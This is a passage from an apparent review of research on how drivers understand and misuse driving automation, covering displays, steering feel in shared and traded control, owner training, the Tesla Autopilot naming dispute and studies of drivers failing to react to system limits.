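- They trusted the system in situations it was not designed for in 11 cases.

The researchers designed display B to be clearer than the older display A, but drivers made 33 errors with B and 31 with A. Novakazi and colleagues conclude that drivers' existing beliefs are the main cause of misuse, and that a better interface alone cannot solve the problem.

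The comparison supports only the conclusion that this redesign did not help these 16 people. The four sources are all beliefs or expectations, with no category for an unclear screen, so the list can't show how much of the problem lies in the display. A display might also correct the largest source, misunderstanding what a mode is for.

Some of the errors look fixable. Drivers who switched Level 2 off by accident eventually saw on the screen that it was off, but not why, and they did it again. One guessed that they were "pressing something that it does not want me to". A message such as "Level 2 off: brake pressed" would have shown them why. Drivers who tried to start Level 3 in the wrong place weren't told why it wouldn't start either, so they kept pressing the buttons. In two cases, drivers responded to a takeover request by moving their hands on the wheel, when the car required them to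 press two buttons. A clearer instruction would help, and so would designing the car to treat hands on the wheel as a valid response.

Other errors could be fixed only by changing how the modes work. Two of the three drivers who were confused after a takeover request had expected the car to return to Level 2. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which drivers preferred to go from Level 3 to manual driving, so reprogramming the car to return to Level 2 would not suit everyone. They recommend one consistent rule, whichever it is, so that drivers can learn it. All of this confusion occurred at the first takeover request, which suggests that drivers can learn such a rule quickly.

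The beliefs that seem hardest to change are those a driver has no reason to check. The researchers told everyone that Level 3 worked only on certain roads and that the car would offer it when it was available. One driver still said afterwards, "You can use it anywhere, everywhere." Another felt fully responsible at all times, reasoning that whoever activates the system is answerable for it, and others cited the law. An on-screen message that the car is now monitoring the road would not refute a belief about who is liable for an accident.

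A display can also create a belief its designers did not intend. According to Novakazi's thesis, the Gothenburg drivers thought the car drove more smoothly and skilfully with display B, although its driving had not changed. They preferred display B because it gave them more information. Showing the mode more clearly may therefore raise drivers' opinion of the automation's abilities, which is a reason to test for overreliance as well as mode awareness.

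### Symbols, colours, words and lights

Drivers see the mode mainly as a symbol about a centimetre wide. Manufacturers use different symbols for the same function, and some symbols for different functions look alike. In *The Usability of Graphical Symbols and Visual Aids*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, Perrier (2022) studied whether this matters. Perrier worked with drivers to design symbols for ACC and lane centring, tested which ones other drivers recognised, and then ran two driving simulator experiments. One compared standard symbols with a new set for ACC, lane centring, lane departure prevention and a Level 3 lane-keeping system.

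Drivers preferred symbols that showed both the action the car had taken over and the cue in the surroundings that it was using to perform it. They also recognised these symbols more readily and made fewer errors with them. Such a symbol for lane centring might combine a steering wheel (the action) with two lane lines (the cue). Perrier found that some existing symbols, notably the standard ones, do not show which actions are automated. For example, a picture of a car between two lines could stand for a function that steers all the time or for one that steers only when the car is about to leave its lane. A driver who mistakes the second for the first may expect steering help in a bend and not get it.

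Even with a good symbol, drivers can disagree about who is responsible. The Delft researchers used ACC and lane-keeping icons from the Leeds research in all 45 images, and respondents still disagreed about who was steering. The steering wheel symbol is a particular problem because it can mean either that the car is steering or that the driver must hold the wheel. Some manufacturers draw the lane-keeping symbol with hands and some without, and a driver may take the version without hands as permission to let go. The distinction matters even more when one feature has both a hands-free and a hands-on mode, as Ford's BlueCruise does.

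A change of colour is quick to see and can show that a function has changed state. Green conventionally means a system is working normally, but the displays in the Delft review used green, blue, white or a mixture of green and white for an active function. Drivers who change cars may have to relearn what the colours mean, and those with poor colour vision may not see the change. An icon that turns from green to grey may meet a legal requirement to show the system's status without showing which task the driver is now responsible for.

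The strongest evidence here is for text. In the Delft study, adding text to the icon helped as much as adding the icon to a blank display had, or slightly more. Text takes longer to read than a colour, so it suits a message that stays on the display better than one that appears in an emergency. Text could also name tasks instead of features. "Steering: you. Speed: car" would describe the situation on the resurfaced bend exactly, whereas a driver who sees a grey lane icon beside a green speed icon has to work it out. The result for the hands message makes this idea promising, but the Delft study didn't test such a display.

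A light on the rim of the steering wheel would be closer to the driver's line of sight than the instrument panel, and it would be on the part of the car that the message is about. If it went out when steering support stopped, a driver looking at the road might notice the change from the corner of their eye. But drivers would have to learn what the light means, since it has no room for an explanation, and they are more likely to miss a light going out than one coming on. Neither the Delft nor the Gothenburg study tested such a light, so this comparison is based on reasoning, not on drivers' behaviour. A sensible design might use the light to attract attention and the text to show what has changed.

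### A crash in Katy, Texas

After a Tesla crashed in Katy, Texas, in 2026, the driver said self-driving was on. Investigators found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor, the Associated Press reported.

The two accounts do not necessarily conflict. In many cars, pressing the accelerator gives the driver control of the speed without switching everything off. In the Gothenburg test car, a short press did this, and only a long press ended Level 2. If the Tesla was in a similar state, a driver could truthfully say that the system was on while he was controlling the speed with the accelerator. After a crash, it is therefore better to ask who was controlling the speed, who was steering and who was supposed to be watching the road than to ask only whether the system was on.

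The finding about the accelerator does not show that the driver was confused about the mode. He may have meant to accelerate, or he may have pressed the wrong pedal while trying to brake, which can happen in a car with no automation. A driver also has a reason to blame the car after a crash. The finding does not show what was on the screen or whether he looked at it. To call this mode confusion, investigators would need evidence that he believed the car was controlling its speed while he was controlling it himself.

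## Steering feel as a source of information

On the resurfaced bend, the lane function stopped steering and the only sign was an icon turning grey. A driver with a hand on the wheel might have noticed without looking down, because the wheel would have started to straighten. How much drivers can learn this way depends on whether the car lets them steer at the same time as the system.

### Steering together or taking turns

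In shared control, the driver and the system both apply force to the steering wheel, and the car follows the combined result. In traded control, only one of them steers at a time, so the system stops steering when the driver turns the wheel. Engineers measure this turning force as torque, in newton metres (Nm). On a wheel 38 cm across, 1 Nm feels like a weight of about half a kilogram hanging from the rim.

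Cars on sale differ in whether they keep assisting when the driver steers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tested four Level 2 systems by steering gently from one side of the lane to the other. Its *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist kept helping throughout, while Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' (GM) Super Cruise stopped centring the car. Tesla drivers then had to switch lane centring back on. Super Cruise could resume by itself, sometimes after a delay, once the driver had returned to the middle of the lane and stopped steering.

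IIHS calls a system cooperative if its lane centring stays on while the driver steers within the lane. This is a low standard, because the system only has to allow the driver's input. The shared control that researchers study goes further by using the force on the wheel to keep the driver informed.

### What the hand can feel

A typical shared-control system predicts where the car will be in about a second and works out how far that is from the path it wants to follow:

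guiding torque = strength × (a × sideways error + b × heading error)

The sideways error is the predicted distance from the path, the heading error is the angle between the car's direction and the path, and *a* and *b* are the weights on these two errors. The designer chooses the strength.

Suppose a system applies 2 Nm for each metre of sideways error, regardless of heading. At the roadworks, the car is in the middle of the correct lane, but the system starts following the old markings and moves its target path 0.6 m to the right. It now pulls the wheel to the right with 1.2 Nm. The driver feels the pull before the car has moved sideways, and can keep the car in place in the lane by holding the wheel still. The pull also shows the driver which way the system is steering, which a "lane centring on" icon does not.

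The firmness of the pull shows roughly how far the car is from the position the system is aiming for. But a pull of 1.2 Nm could come from an error of 0.6 m in one car and 0.3 m in another that pulls twice as hard for the same error, so a driver who changes cars has to learn the feel again. Some manufacturers make the wheel resist strongly when the driver starts to turn it, then reduce the resistance as the driver continues. This makes the system easier to override, but makes it harder to judge the size of the error from the force.

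The driver can also feel steering assistance stop, but only if the system was applying noticeable force. In a bend, the tyres push the steering back towards straight ahead, so the steering wheel moves under the driver's hand when the system stops applying torque. On a straight road with the car already centred, the system applies almost no torque, so the driver feels no change when it stops.

### Constant guidance or help only when the car strays

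A simulator experiment tested whether it is better to guide drivers all the time or only when they stray. Thirty-two people drove the same 12 km single-lane road five times, at a fixed 100 km/h with no other traffic. They had no guidance on one drive and a different kind on each of the other four. Two kinds were continuous, one twice as strong as the other. The other two began only when the system predicted that the car would be more than 0.5 m from the lane centre. One of these stopped as soon as the car was back within 0.5 m, while the other continued until the car was almost centred.

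Near the end of each drive, the guidance stopped without warning 41 m before a bend. The participants knew this might happen, but not when. The table compares that bend with an identical one earlier in the drive.

| Guidance | Average distance from lane centre before the shutdown | Largest distance in the earlier bend | Largest distance in the bend after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 m | 0.44 m | 0.46 m |
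| Beyond 0.5 m only | 0.21 m | 0.42 m | 0.46 m |
| From 0.5 m back to the centre | 0.19 m | 0.37 m | 0.48 m |
| Continuous | 0.16 m | 0.34 m | 0.56 m |
| Continuous, double strength | 0.14 m | 0.27 m | 0.68 m |

All four kinds of guidance prevented large errors about equally well, but continuous guidance kept drivers closer to the centre. Drivers were also more satisfied with the normal continuous version than with the one that acted only beyond 0.5 m, which some found annoying and hard to interpret.

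When the guidance stopped, drivers who had been using the double-strength version strayed significantly further than those who had been steering unaided. This is an aftereffect, in which drivers keep compensating for a force that is no longer there. Drivers who had been resisting the continuous guidance just before it stopped tended to swerve further towards the inside of the bend.

The swerves were brief, and even with the double-strength version, drivers were on average never less than 3.7 seconds from crossing the lane edge after the shutdown, compared with 5.2 seconds on the same bend without guidance. The aftereffect therefore reduced the safety margin, but on this empty road it left enough to recover.

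After drives with continuous guidance, participants usually mentioned that they had noticed the shutdown. When guidance acted only beyond 0.5 m from the centre, most did not notice. They could not have, because they spent less than 3% of the time that far out, so an absence of guidance was normal and could not show that the system had failed. This evidence comes from remarks after the drive, not from a formal test, but it fits the case for continuous displays of cruise control's limits.

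The strength of the guidance also matters. The experimenters calculated how well each version would have steered with no hands on the wheel. The normal continuous version would have averaged 0.29 m from the centre, worse than a driver alone, while driver and system together averaged 0.16 m. The double-strength version would have averaged 0.16 m by itself, so drivers could let go with almost no loss of accuracy, and some nearly did. Guidance that is too weak to steer well alone gives drivers a reason to keep holding the wheel, which lets them feel what the system is doing.

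### The case against constant guidance

De Winter and Dodou argued in *Preparing drivers for dangerous situations* (2011) that systems should help only when drivers exceed a tolerance limit. Part of their argument concerns skill, and they describe an experiment in which people had to move a lever to a target they couldn't see. One group had a physical block at the target in 83% of practice trials, and another had it less and less often. The group with more guidance was less accurate once the block was gone, especially after a night's sleep. Drivers who always have guidance might likewise lose the habit of steering by what they see.

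The comparison with driving is loose, because the lever task was new to the participants and most drivers already know how to steer. De Winter and Dodou's point about authority applies more directly to Level 2. A force on the wheel reduces the traffic situation to a push left or right, and the driver has to decide whether to follow or resist it. If an obstacle lies in the middle of the lane and the system guides the car along the centre, the driver has to steer against the guidance to avoid it. De Winter and Dodou cite an earlier simulator study in which shared control increased collisions for this reason.

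Traded control avoids that struggle, but only if the driver is ready to take the wheel and knows that the system will let go.

### What owners expect when they turn the wheel

*Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,260 owners of cars with one of the four systems that IIHS had tested. The owners watched a video of a car moving from side to side within its lane and said how they thought their own system would respond. In every group, including Tesla and GM owners, most believed the system would stay on, and only a small minority thought it would switch off completely. These owners knew their displays reasonably well, because the survey excluded anyone who couldn't point to the lane centring symbol in a picture of the instrument panel.

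The owners then watched videos filmed from a car of their own make with the automation on. The videos showed either an empty road or a pickup truck towing a trailer in the next lane. In one video the pickup drove steadily but close to the lane line, and in another it first weaved in and out of its lane. The table shows what owners said they would do.

| Response | Tesla | GM | Ford | Nissan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
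| Steer to one side on an empty road | 11% | 16% | 22% | 22% |
| Steer to one side when passing the steady pickup | 27% | 33% | 39% | 37% |
| Steer to one side when passing the weaving pickup | 33% | 33% | 44% | 41% |
| Keep both hands off the wheel when passing the weaving pickup | 9% | 11% | 7% | 3% |

After Mueller and colleagues adjusted the steering results for what people said they would do without automation, owners of the cooperative systems (Ford and Nissan) were 36% more likely than other owners to steer to one side on the empty road, 26% more likely with the steady pickup and 29% more likely with the weaving one. They were also 48% less likely to keep their hands off the wheel when passing the weaving pickup, but few owners in either group would do so (about 5% compared with 10%). Most people in every group said they would have both hands on the wheel.

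The owners had not understood what the manufacturers intended. A Tesla owner who nudges the wheel and believes that lane centring is still on is confused about the mode. Preventing this confusion is one argument for switching lane centring off when the driver steers, since the driver and the system then never steer at once. Mueller and colleagues suggest that people expect the support to continue because other features, such as automatic emergency braking, stay on when the driver steers. Drivers may also find it hard to recognise what lane centring is doing.

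Owners also misunderstood when they could take their hands off the wheel. The GM and Ford systems allow hands-free driving on certain roads, and the manufacturers advertise this heavily, yet 59% of GM owners and 46% of Ford owners thought their systems were not designed for extended hands-free use. The Tesla and Nissan systems required hands on the wheel, but 45% of Tesla owners and 38% of Nissan owners believed they could let go for 30 seconds or longer.

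It is odd that the switching off should make Tesla and GM owners less willing to steer if most of them think their systems stay on. Mueller explains in the IIHS summary that repeatedly reactivating the system is a nuisance, so drivers may learn to avoid steering without working out why. An experiment at Stanford University supports the idea that inconvenience affects whether drivers intervene. Mok, Johns and colleagues had a simulated car weave within its lane. Ten people could correct it only by pressing a button that switched the automation off, and five of them intervened. Another ten could also take the wheel briefly and let the automation resume when they released it, and nine of them intervened. Four of the five who intervened in the button-only group grabbed the wheel first, although nobody had told them that this might work.

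The survey is weaker evidence of cause because it compares two brands with two others, so any other difference between the cars or their buyers could explain the results. It also records what people watching a video said they would do. IIHS still considers the risk serious enough to act on, and its rating protocol, *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (2024), states that lane centring should encourage drivers to share the steering.

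### Feeling in control when the car steers towards a motorcycle

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* compares shared and traded control when the automation makes a dangerous mistake. Meaningful human control is the principle that an automated system should respond to the reasons of the people concerned, and that at least one person should be able to influence the system and know that they are responsible. Drivers rated statements based on parts of this principle, such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle", from 1 to 10.

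Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. The car drove at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-lane road, overtaking slower traffic while other vehicles approached. Each person made four drives with shared control and four with traded control. With traded control, the steering support switched off when the driver applied more than 0.2 Nm of torque, and returned gradually after the driver had relaxed for a second. Once in every drive, the car steered towards a motorcycle without warning and would have hit it if the driver had not intervened.

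With shared control, drivers reacted sooner, used less peak force, and kept a longer minimum time to collision with the motorcycle. Minimum time to collision is the fairer comparison because the experimenters defined a reaction differently for the two versions. It was modestly longer with shared control, by about a third of a standard deviation (p = 0.03).

Drivers also gave shared control higher ratings for having enough control, understanding the car and working with it. These comparisons were exploratory, with no correction for the number of tests. Some drivers commented that gentle forces helped them understand what the car was going to do, while strong ones felt intrusive.

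Ratings of responsibility were high for both versions and did not differ significantly, perhaps because the experimenters had told all the drivers that they would need to intervene. In the comments, however, one driver reported feeling less responsible when shared control seemed to force a manoeuvre, and another when traded control left them with nothing to do at the wheel.

The experimenters predicted 15 links between ratings and behaviour but confirmed only one. The more the driver and the car pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car had understood their intentions. The car was following a recorded path that did not adapt to anyone, so designers could make drivers feel understood just by softening the steering. Contrary to prediction, drivers who reacted later to the motorcycle tended to feel more in control, which suggests that a driver's sense of control is poor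 evidence of how much control they have.

### What the wheel leaves out

The steering wheel lets the driver feel the system's intended path immediately, without looking, but the driver still has to know whether that path is safe. In the Delft experiment, a pull to one side warned only drivers who had seen the motorcycle. Like a display, the wheel can't reveal an obstacle the system has missed. It also doesn't show whether ACC is about to brake.

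Steering feel also requires a hand on the wheel, and only about a quarter of the owners in the Mueller survey said they never used their system with both hands off. In a car such as the Ford, which combines cooperative steering with a hands-free mode, drivers lose this information whenever they let go. They are also slower to correct a mistake. Mueller and colleagues cite studies in which people responded sooner when their hands were already on the wheel, and drifted further from the middle of the lane if they had been driving hands-free.

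## What drivers are told beforehand and what they remember

Displays, messages and steering feel inform drivers only while they are using the car. An operating limit is easiest to explain before the first trip, because nobody has to act on it yet, but the driver may have to remember it for months before needing it.

### Three descriptions of the same cruise control

Beggiato and Krems (2013) tested how much a first description matters and how long its effects last. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, gives an account of the experiment. Fifty-one people formed three matched groups of 17, and each group read a different description of ACC:

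- a correct one, which covered the problems drivers would meet
- an incomplete one, which idealised the system and left those problems out
- an incorrect one, which added warnings about problems that never occurred

Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks, with an identical ACC system. They filled in questionnaires about how the system worked and how much they trusted it. The experimenters also recorded how often they completed a visual task during each drive. A driver who expects trouble should spend less time on such a task, so it added a measure of behaviour to the questionnaires, though not of braking or steering.

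| Description | Trust and acceptance over the three drives | Caution where ACC might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily | Drivers did less of the visual task from the start |
| Incomplete | Fell steadily and did not recover | Drivers cut back only after meeting the problem once |
| Incorrect | Started lower, then rose | Caution about the false problems had faded by the second drive |

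Drivers given the correct description didn't have to experience a failure to learn about it. A first failure is harmless in a simulator but could cause a crash on a motorway. The results also give manufacturers a commercial reason to be frank. Drivers who knew about the problems in advance trusted the system more after encountering them, while those who had read the idealised description trusted it less each time.

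With experience, all three groups' beliefs about ACC moved towards those of the correctly informed group. This was an improvement for the people who had read false warnings, since the problems they forgot did not exist, but they had no way of knowing that. Until the event happens, a driver cannot tell a true warning about a rare event from a false one, so a driver who discards a false warning after two uneventful drives will probably discard a true one too.

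### Real limits fade as well

For *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) had fifteen people who had never used ACC read the owner's manual and then drive a test car along the same route on real roads ten times in two months. They had correct information about real limits, but Beggiato's thesis reports that the limits they did not encounter still tended to disappear from their mental models.

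Learning, trust and acceptance all followed the power law of practice, in which each doubling of experience brings the same proportional change. If the effort of using ACC falls by a fifth between the first drive and the second, for example, it will fall by another fifth by the fourth drive and another by the eighth. Most of the change therefore comes early, and in this study all three had levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 km and 3.5 hours.

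Drivers are unlikely to encounter a rare problem in that time. If a driver encounters a particular limit of the system once every 50 hours of use on average, the chance of encountering it in the first 3.5 hours is about 7% (1 − e^(−3.5/50)). In a group of 15, about 14 people would have settled on how much to trust the system before encountering that limit.

Drivers may have forgotten the system's limits faster by repeating one route ten times than they would have with more varied use, because drivers who meet no sharp bends are not reminded of the limits that apply there. But many owners drive mostly between home and work, so the repeated route may be fairly close to ordinary use. The study measured forgetting with questionnaires and did not test whether drivers who had forgotten a limit would also fail to react to it.

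### Six months with a new car

Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, studied people who had just bought their first car with ACC. These owners learned about ACC as owners normally do, without a special description to read. Over about six months, 37 of them answered the same questions six times. Eight questions covered what ACC does and 15 covered its limits. Owners also rated their confidence in their answers.

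| | Start | 4 weeks | 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about what ACC does | 89.5% | 90.2% | 87.8% |
| Correct answers about its limits | 57.5% | 64.5% | 65.9% |
| Confidence | 70.6% | 79.4% | 84.1% |

Owners knew from the start what ACC was for. Of the 15 questions about its limits, 12 were true-or-false, so someone who guessed on those and missed the other three would score 40% on average. After six months of ownership, the typical score had risen from between eight and nine to about ten, but the gain fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Confidence rose much more clearly (p < 0.001) and kept rising after the first month, when knowledge of the limits had almost stopped improving.

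By the end of the six months, 12 of the 37 owners had fairly weak knowledge (67% correct overall) but high confidence. Their scores had dropped by 3.6 percentage points while their confidence had risen by 18.5. Carney and colleagues grouped owners by their final results, which exaggerates such contrasts because anyone whose score happened to dip on the last test was more likely to land in a weak group. The size of the group is still worrying, because these owners believe they already know the answers and so have little reason to open the manual.

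Twenty-seven of the owners then drove in a simulator, where ACC failed to respond to several hazards. In one case, the vehicle ahead changed lanes, revealing a slow motorcycle, and the car accelerated towards it. Carney and colleagues compared these owners with two groups that researchers had formed by screening and training participants for an earlier experiment. One of those groups had answered 93% of questions about ACC correctly and the other 66%, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity that published both studies.

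The well-informed group reacted to the motorcycle sooner than the owners did (p = 0.02). The two groups did not differ significantly when the vehicle ahead drifted towards the hard shoulder and ACC lost track of it, or when a lane change revealed roadworks. After six months of ordinary use, the owners did no better than the well-prepared drivers in any of these events, and did worse in one. The comparison slightly favours preparation, because the well-informed drivers took the test soon after their training and the researchers had selected them partly for what they knew.

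Among the 27 owners alone, those who scored higher on the questions did not react significantly faster to any of the three hazards. Carney and colleagues found a link between scores and reaction times only when they added the two earlier groups, whose scores were much further apart. A large gap in knowledge makes a difference on the road, though a few more points on a questionnaire may make little.

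Drivers do learn about a failure when they experience it. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015), Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues exposed 26 people, some of whom already used ACC, to a critical situation in which the system failed. The users' beliefs about ACC, but not their trust in it, influenced how they reacted, and those beliefs became more accurate afterwards. The owners in the six-month study may have learned so little about limits because few of them experienced such a failure.

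### One car with two names

In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) gave participants the same facts about a driving system and changed only how they presented them. Ninety people who had never driven a Level 2 car learned to use Cadillac's Super Cruise, which allows hands-free driving on mapped motorways. The researchers covered the car's badges and gave the system one of two invented names.

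The automated driving system was called "DriveAssist" for half the participants and "AutonoDrive" for the other half. The DriveAssist training stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, and included a photograph of a driver with hands resting near the wheel. The AutonoDrive training stressed what the system could do. Its photograph showed a driver smiling, with hands behind the head, and the narrator of its video read the passages about limits quickly and in a flat voice. Both versions contained the same safety information. Participants learned from a printed guide, a video or a demonstration on the road, then drove about 50 km on a motorway themselves. They answered questions before and after the drive.

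| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Knew after driving that the system does not respond to vehicles at its sides | 84% | 44% |
| Knew after driving that it does not respond to vehicles behind | 89% | 69% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 11% | 42% |

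Before driving, all but two of the 90 people correctly answered that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over. The AutonoDrive group understood their responsibility as well as the others did, but had a much less accurate idea of what might go wrong. Before the drive, they were more confident than the DriveAssist group that the car would avoid a crash by itself in all eight situations described to them, such as a deer walking towards the lane.

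After the drive, the groups differed significantly in only three of those eight situations. They converged because the DriveAssist group had become more confident, significantly so in five of the eight situations, and not because the AutonoDrive group had become more realistic. Beggiato and Krems also found convergence, but for the opposite reason. Before the drive, 27% of the DriveAssist group expected the system to slow down for a tight curve if the driver had set too high a speed. Afterwards 62% did, although the system could not be relied on to do this.

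Singer and Jenness suggest that people formed a good general impression during a smooth drive and applied it to situations they had not encountered. In Beggiato and Krems's simulator, ACC reached its actual limits on every trip, so experience corrected drivers' false beliefs. A drive on a quiet motorway in dry daylight gave people almost no experience that could correct such beliefs.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the name, because the name, wording, pictures and tone of voice all changed together. Keeping hands away from the wheel is also not a misuse of a hands-free system. A better measure is how quickly drivers took over when the system handed back control at the end of its mapped road, and this did not differ significantly between the two presentations. But the researcher in the passenger seat often told slow drivers to take the wheel, which would have hidden a difference.

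A simulator avoids that problem because researchers don't have to step in when a driver makes a mistake. Singer and Jenness describe a German simulator study of a Level 3 car, in which Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) gave people introductory material designed to either raise or lower their trust. Those who read the trust-raising version looked away from the road for longer, took over more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash. An introduction can therefore affect how people drive as well as how they answer a questionnaire.

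### The dispute over Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

The best-known argument about names concerns Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, both of which the driver must supervise at all times. After the fatal Autopilot crash of 2016, a member of the US National Transportation Safety Board warned that the name might lead drivers to think they did not need to pay attention. Singer and Jenness cite two later surveys that support this concern. Nees (2018) found that consumers associated the name Autopilot with more automation than the names of rival Level 2 systems. Teoh (2020) found that people were more likely to think it safe to do things other than drive while using a system called Autopilot. Both surveys measured beliefs rather than driving behavior.

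California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers in the state, took Tesla to an administrative court over its marketing. Its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* describes the accusations, filed in November 2023. The department objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a statement that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla later changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

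A judge heard the case in July 2025. SCVNews' *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After Administrative Case* reports that the judge found the use of "Autopilot" misleading and unlawful, and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV accepted the finding but softened the penalty, putting the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and giving Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name. (The Los Angeles Times' *DMV decides not to suspend Tesla sales in California over deceptive marketing* (2026) gives the period as 90 days.) On 17 February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

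Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names for years, according to Electrek (2026). That argument is about whether the department acted fairly and is irrelevant to whether buyers misunderstood the names.

Tesla has gone further in Europe. Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026) reports that the company renamed the feature "Tesla Assisted Driving" there in October 2026, after Germany called the old name misleading. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) describes the change as a step towards getting the system approved. In the United States, the feature is still called Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

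The American name keeps the claim and adds a correction in brackets. Singer and Jenness's results give some reason to doubt that this is enough, because the AutonoDrive group overestimated the system even though 42% of them thought its name exaggerated what it could do. But those 42% may not have been the people who overestimated it, and the experiment did not test a name with a correction attached.

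A better name will not remove the problem either. In the survey of owners by Mueller and colleagues, mistaken beliefs about driving hands-free were almost as common with Nissan's more modestly named ProPILOT Assist as with Tesla's system. Names are still worth correcting because changing them costs little and even people who never open the manual see them. Drivers in Europe and the United States will be using related Tesla systems under very different names, so Tesla could compare the two markets. Differences in roads, laws and software would complicate the comparison.

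### Practising before the first trip

A driver can know a rule and still handle the situation badly. Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi tested whether practice in virtual reality would help more than a video in *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (2020). They divided 84 people, with an average age of 24, into four groups of 21. One group had no preparation. Another read explanations and watched videos of the situations in which control passes between driver and car. The other two practised those situations in a headset, one group with a game controller and the other with a steering wheel and pedals.

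All of them then drove a simulated Level 3 car that gave ten seconds' notice when it needed the driver. In the first takeover, people who had received any of the three kinds of preparation performed better than those who had received none. But the quality of the takeover improved only for those who had practised with a wheel and pedals. The two headset groups spent the same time on the same materials, just under an hour on average, so the advantage probably came from making the right movements. After three takeovers on the simulator, all the groups performed about equally well.

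This experiment measured driving, but it taught drivers to respond to a cue from the car. At Level 2, the harder task is to recognise without a takeover request that the car is about to fail, and it is less clear that practice with a headset would help with that. The benefit was also short-lived in one sense, because the unprepared drivers caught up after a few takeovers. Practice mattered most for the first takeover, which a driver on a real road has to get right without rehearsal.

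Showing drivers the system working well beforehand may even do harm, because they don't see it fail. In Singer and Jenness's experiment, some participants first rode as passengers while a researcher demonstrated the system on a motorway. They found this more useful than the video for learning how to switch the system on. When they drove, they kept their feet away from the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 58% for people who had read the printed guide and 49% for those who had seen the video. They were also the least likely to retake the wheel within four seconds when the system handed back control.

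Dealers could offer better demonstrations, but their knowledge varies. Singer and Jenness cite a study in which researchers posed as customers of six brands around Boston and found that many salespeople gave inadequate or wrong information about safety-critical features. A dealer also cannot safely drive at a stationary lorry to show that the car may not brake. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure*, which took 16 people new to ACC through rare situations in a simulator, makes the same point and calls for other ways to teach drivers about such situations. A short virtual drive in the showroom could include failures that are unsafe to demonstrate on the road.

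### Why good experience removes good advice

Drivers can stop keeping a warning in mind for two reasons, which need different remedies. One is that nothing reminds them of it. If a driver never comes across a stopped vehicle, the warning about stopped vehicles fades, and a reminder would restore it.

Manuals usually state that adaptive cruise control (ACC) "may not" respond to stopped vehicles, but drivers often don't see it fail. If ACC brakes for a stopped vehicle nine times out of ten, 59% of drivers will see it succeed in each of their first five encounters (0.9⁵). Repeating the warning will not persuade these drivers, because they now have their own evidence against it. A more useful message would state that the car usually brakes for stopped vehicles but sometimes doesn't, which fits what they have seen.

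Beggiato's thesis recommends that cars periodically remind drivers of the limits, for example through a tutoring system on the dashboard screen, because drivers' memory of them fades. The thesis did not test this recommendation. The closest test is the experiment by Monsaingeon and colleagues, where drivers who saw pop-ups near a limit knew more about two of the 12 points in the questionnaire. That study lasted three weeks, too short to show whether drivers would still remember after months without a reminder.

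Timing probably matters more than repetition. Suppose a commuter makes 40 trips a month and meets a stationary queue at motorway speed on two of them. A reminder at the start of every trip would be relevant on 5% of trips, and even then it might come 20 minutes too early. A message based on live traffic data, such as "Queue in 1 km: cruise control may not brake for stopped cars", might appear four times a month and be correct twice. At 110 km/h, the driver would see it about 33 seconds before reaching the queue, shortly before the brake lights came into view, and could then watch what the car did.

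These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any limit the car can predict. Sharp bends and toll booths are on the map, and the car can detect when it is going too fast to recognise stationary objects. A reminder at that moment refreshes the driver's memory and connects the limit with the kind of road where it applies, so it may also help on later trips. Like other status information, it can't guarantee that the driver will act, and some drivers have crashed despite having been told about a limit.

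The car can't predict when it will reach some other limits. It can't show a reminder about a motorcycle it hasn't detected, and traffic data may not yet include a queue that formed a minute ago. In these cases drivers can rely only on what they learned earlier, and they may never have been told about the limit if the manual has a gap, as Ford's did for BlueCruise.

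## Drivers who were told the limits and still did not act

Drivers can learn about a limit and still fail to act when the car reaches it. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested this on a closed track in Sweden. The researchers described the system's limits to the drivers and told them to supervise it, but after half an hour of nearly perfect automated driving, 21 of the 76 drivers hit an obstacle in their lane.

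### Half an hour of smooth driving, then an obstacle

The 106 participants in the three experiments were Volvo employees who did not develop automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that followed a robot-controlled car along a rural road at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. Special software very reliably kept the XC90 in its lane and maintained the gap to the car ahead. Two researchers rode along, one as a safety driver.

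After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. Drivers could first see the obstacle from a crest about 11 seconds away, but the car in front then hid it. When it reappeared, drivers had about three seconds, or 60 m, to steer or brake.

| What the researchers told drivers | Reminders | Drivers | Result |
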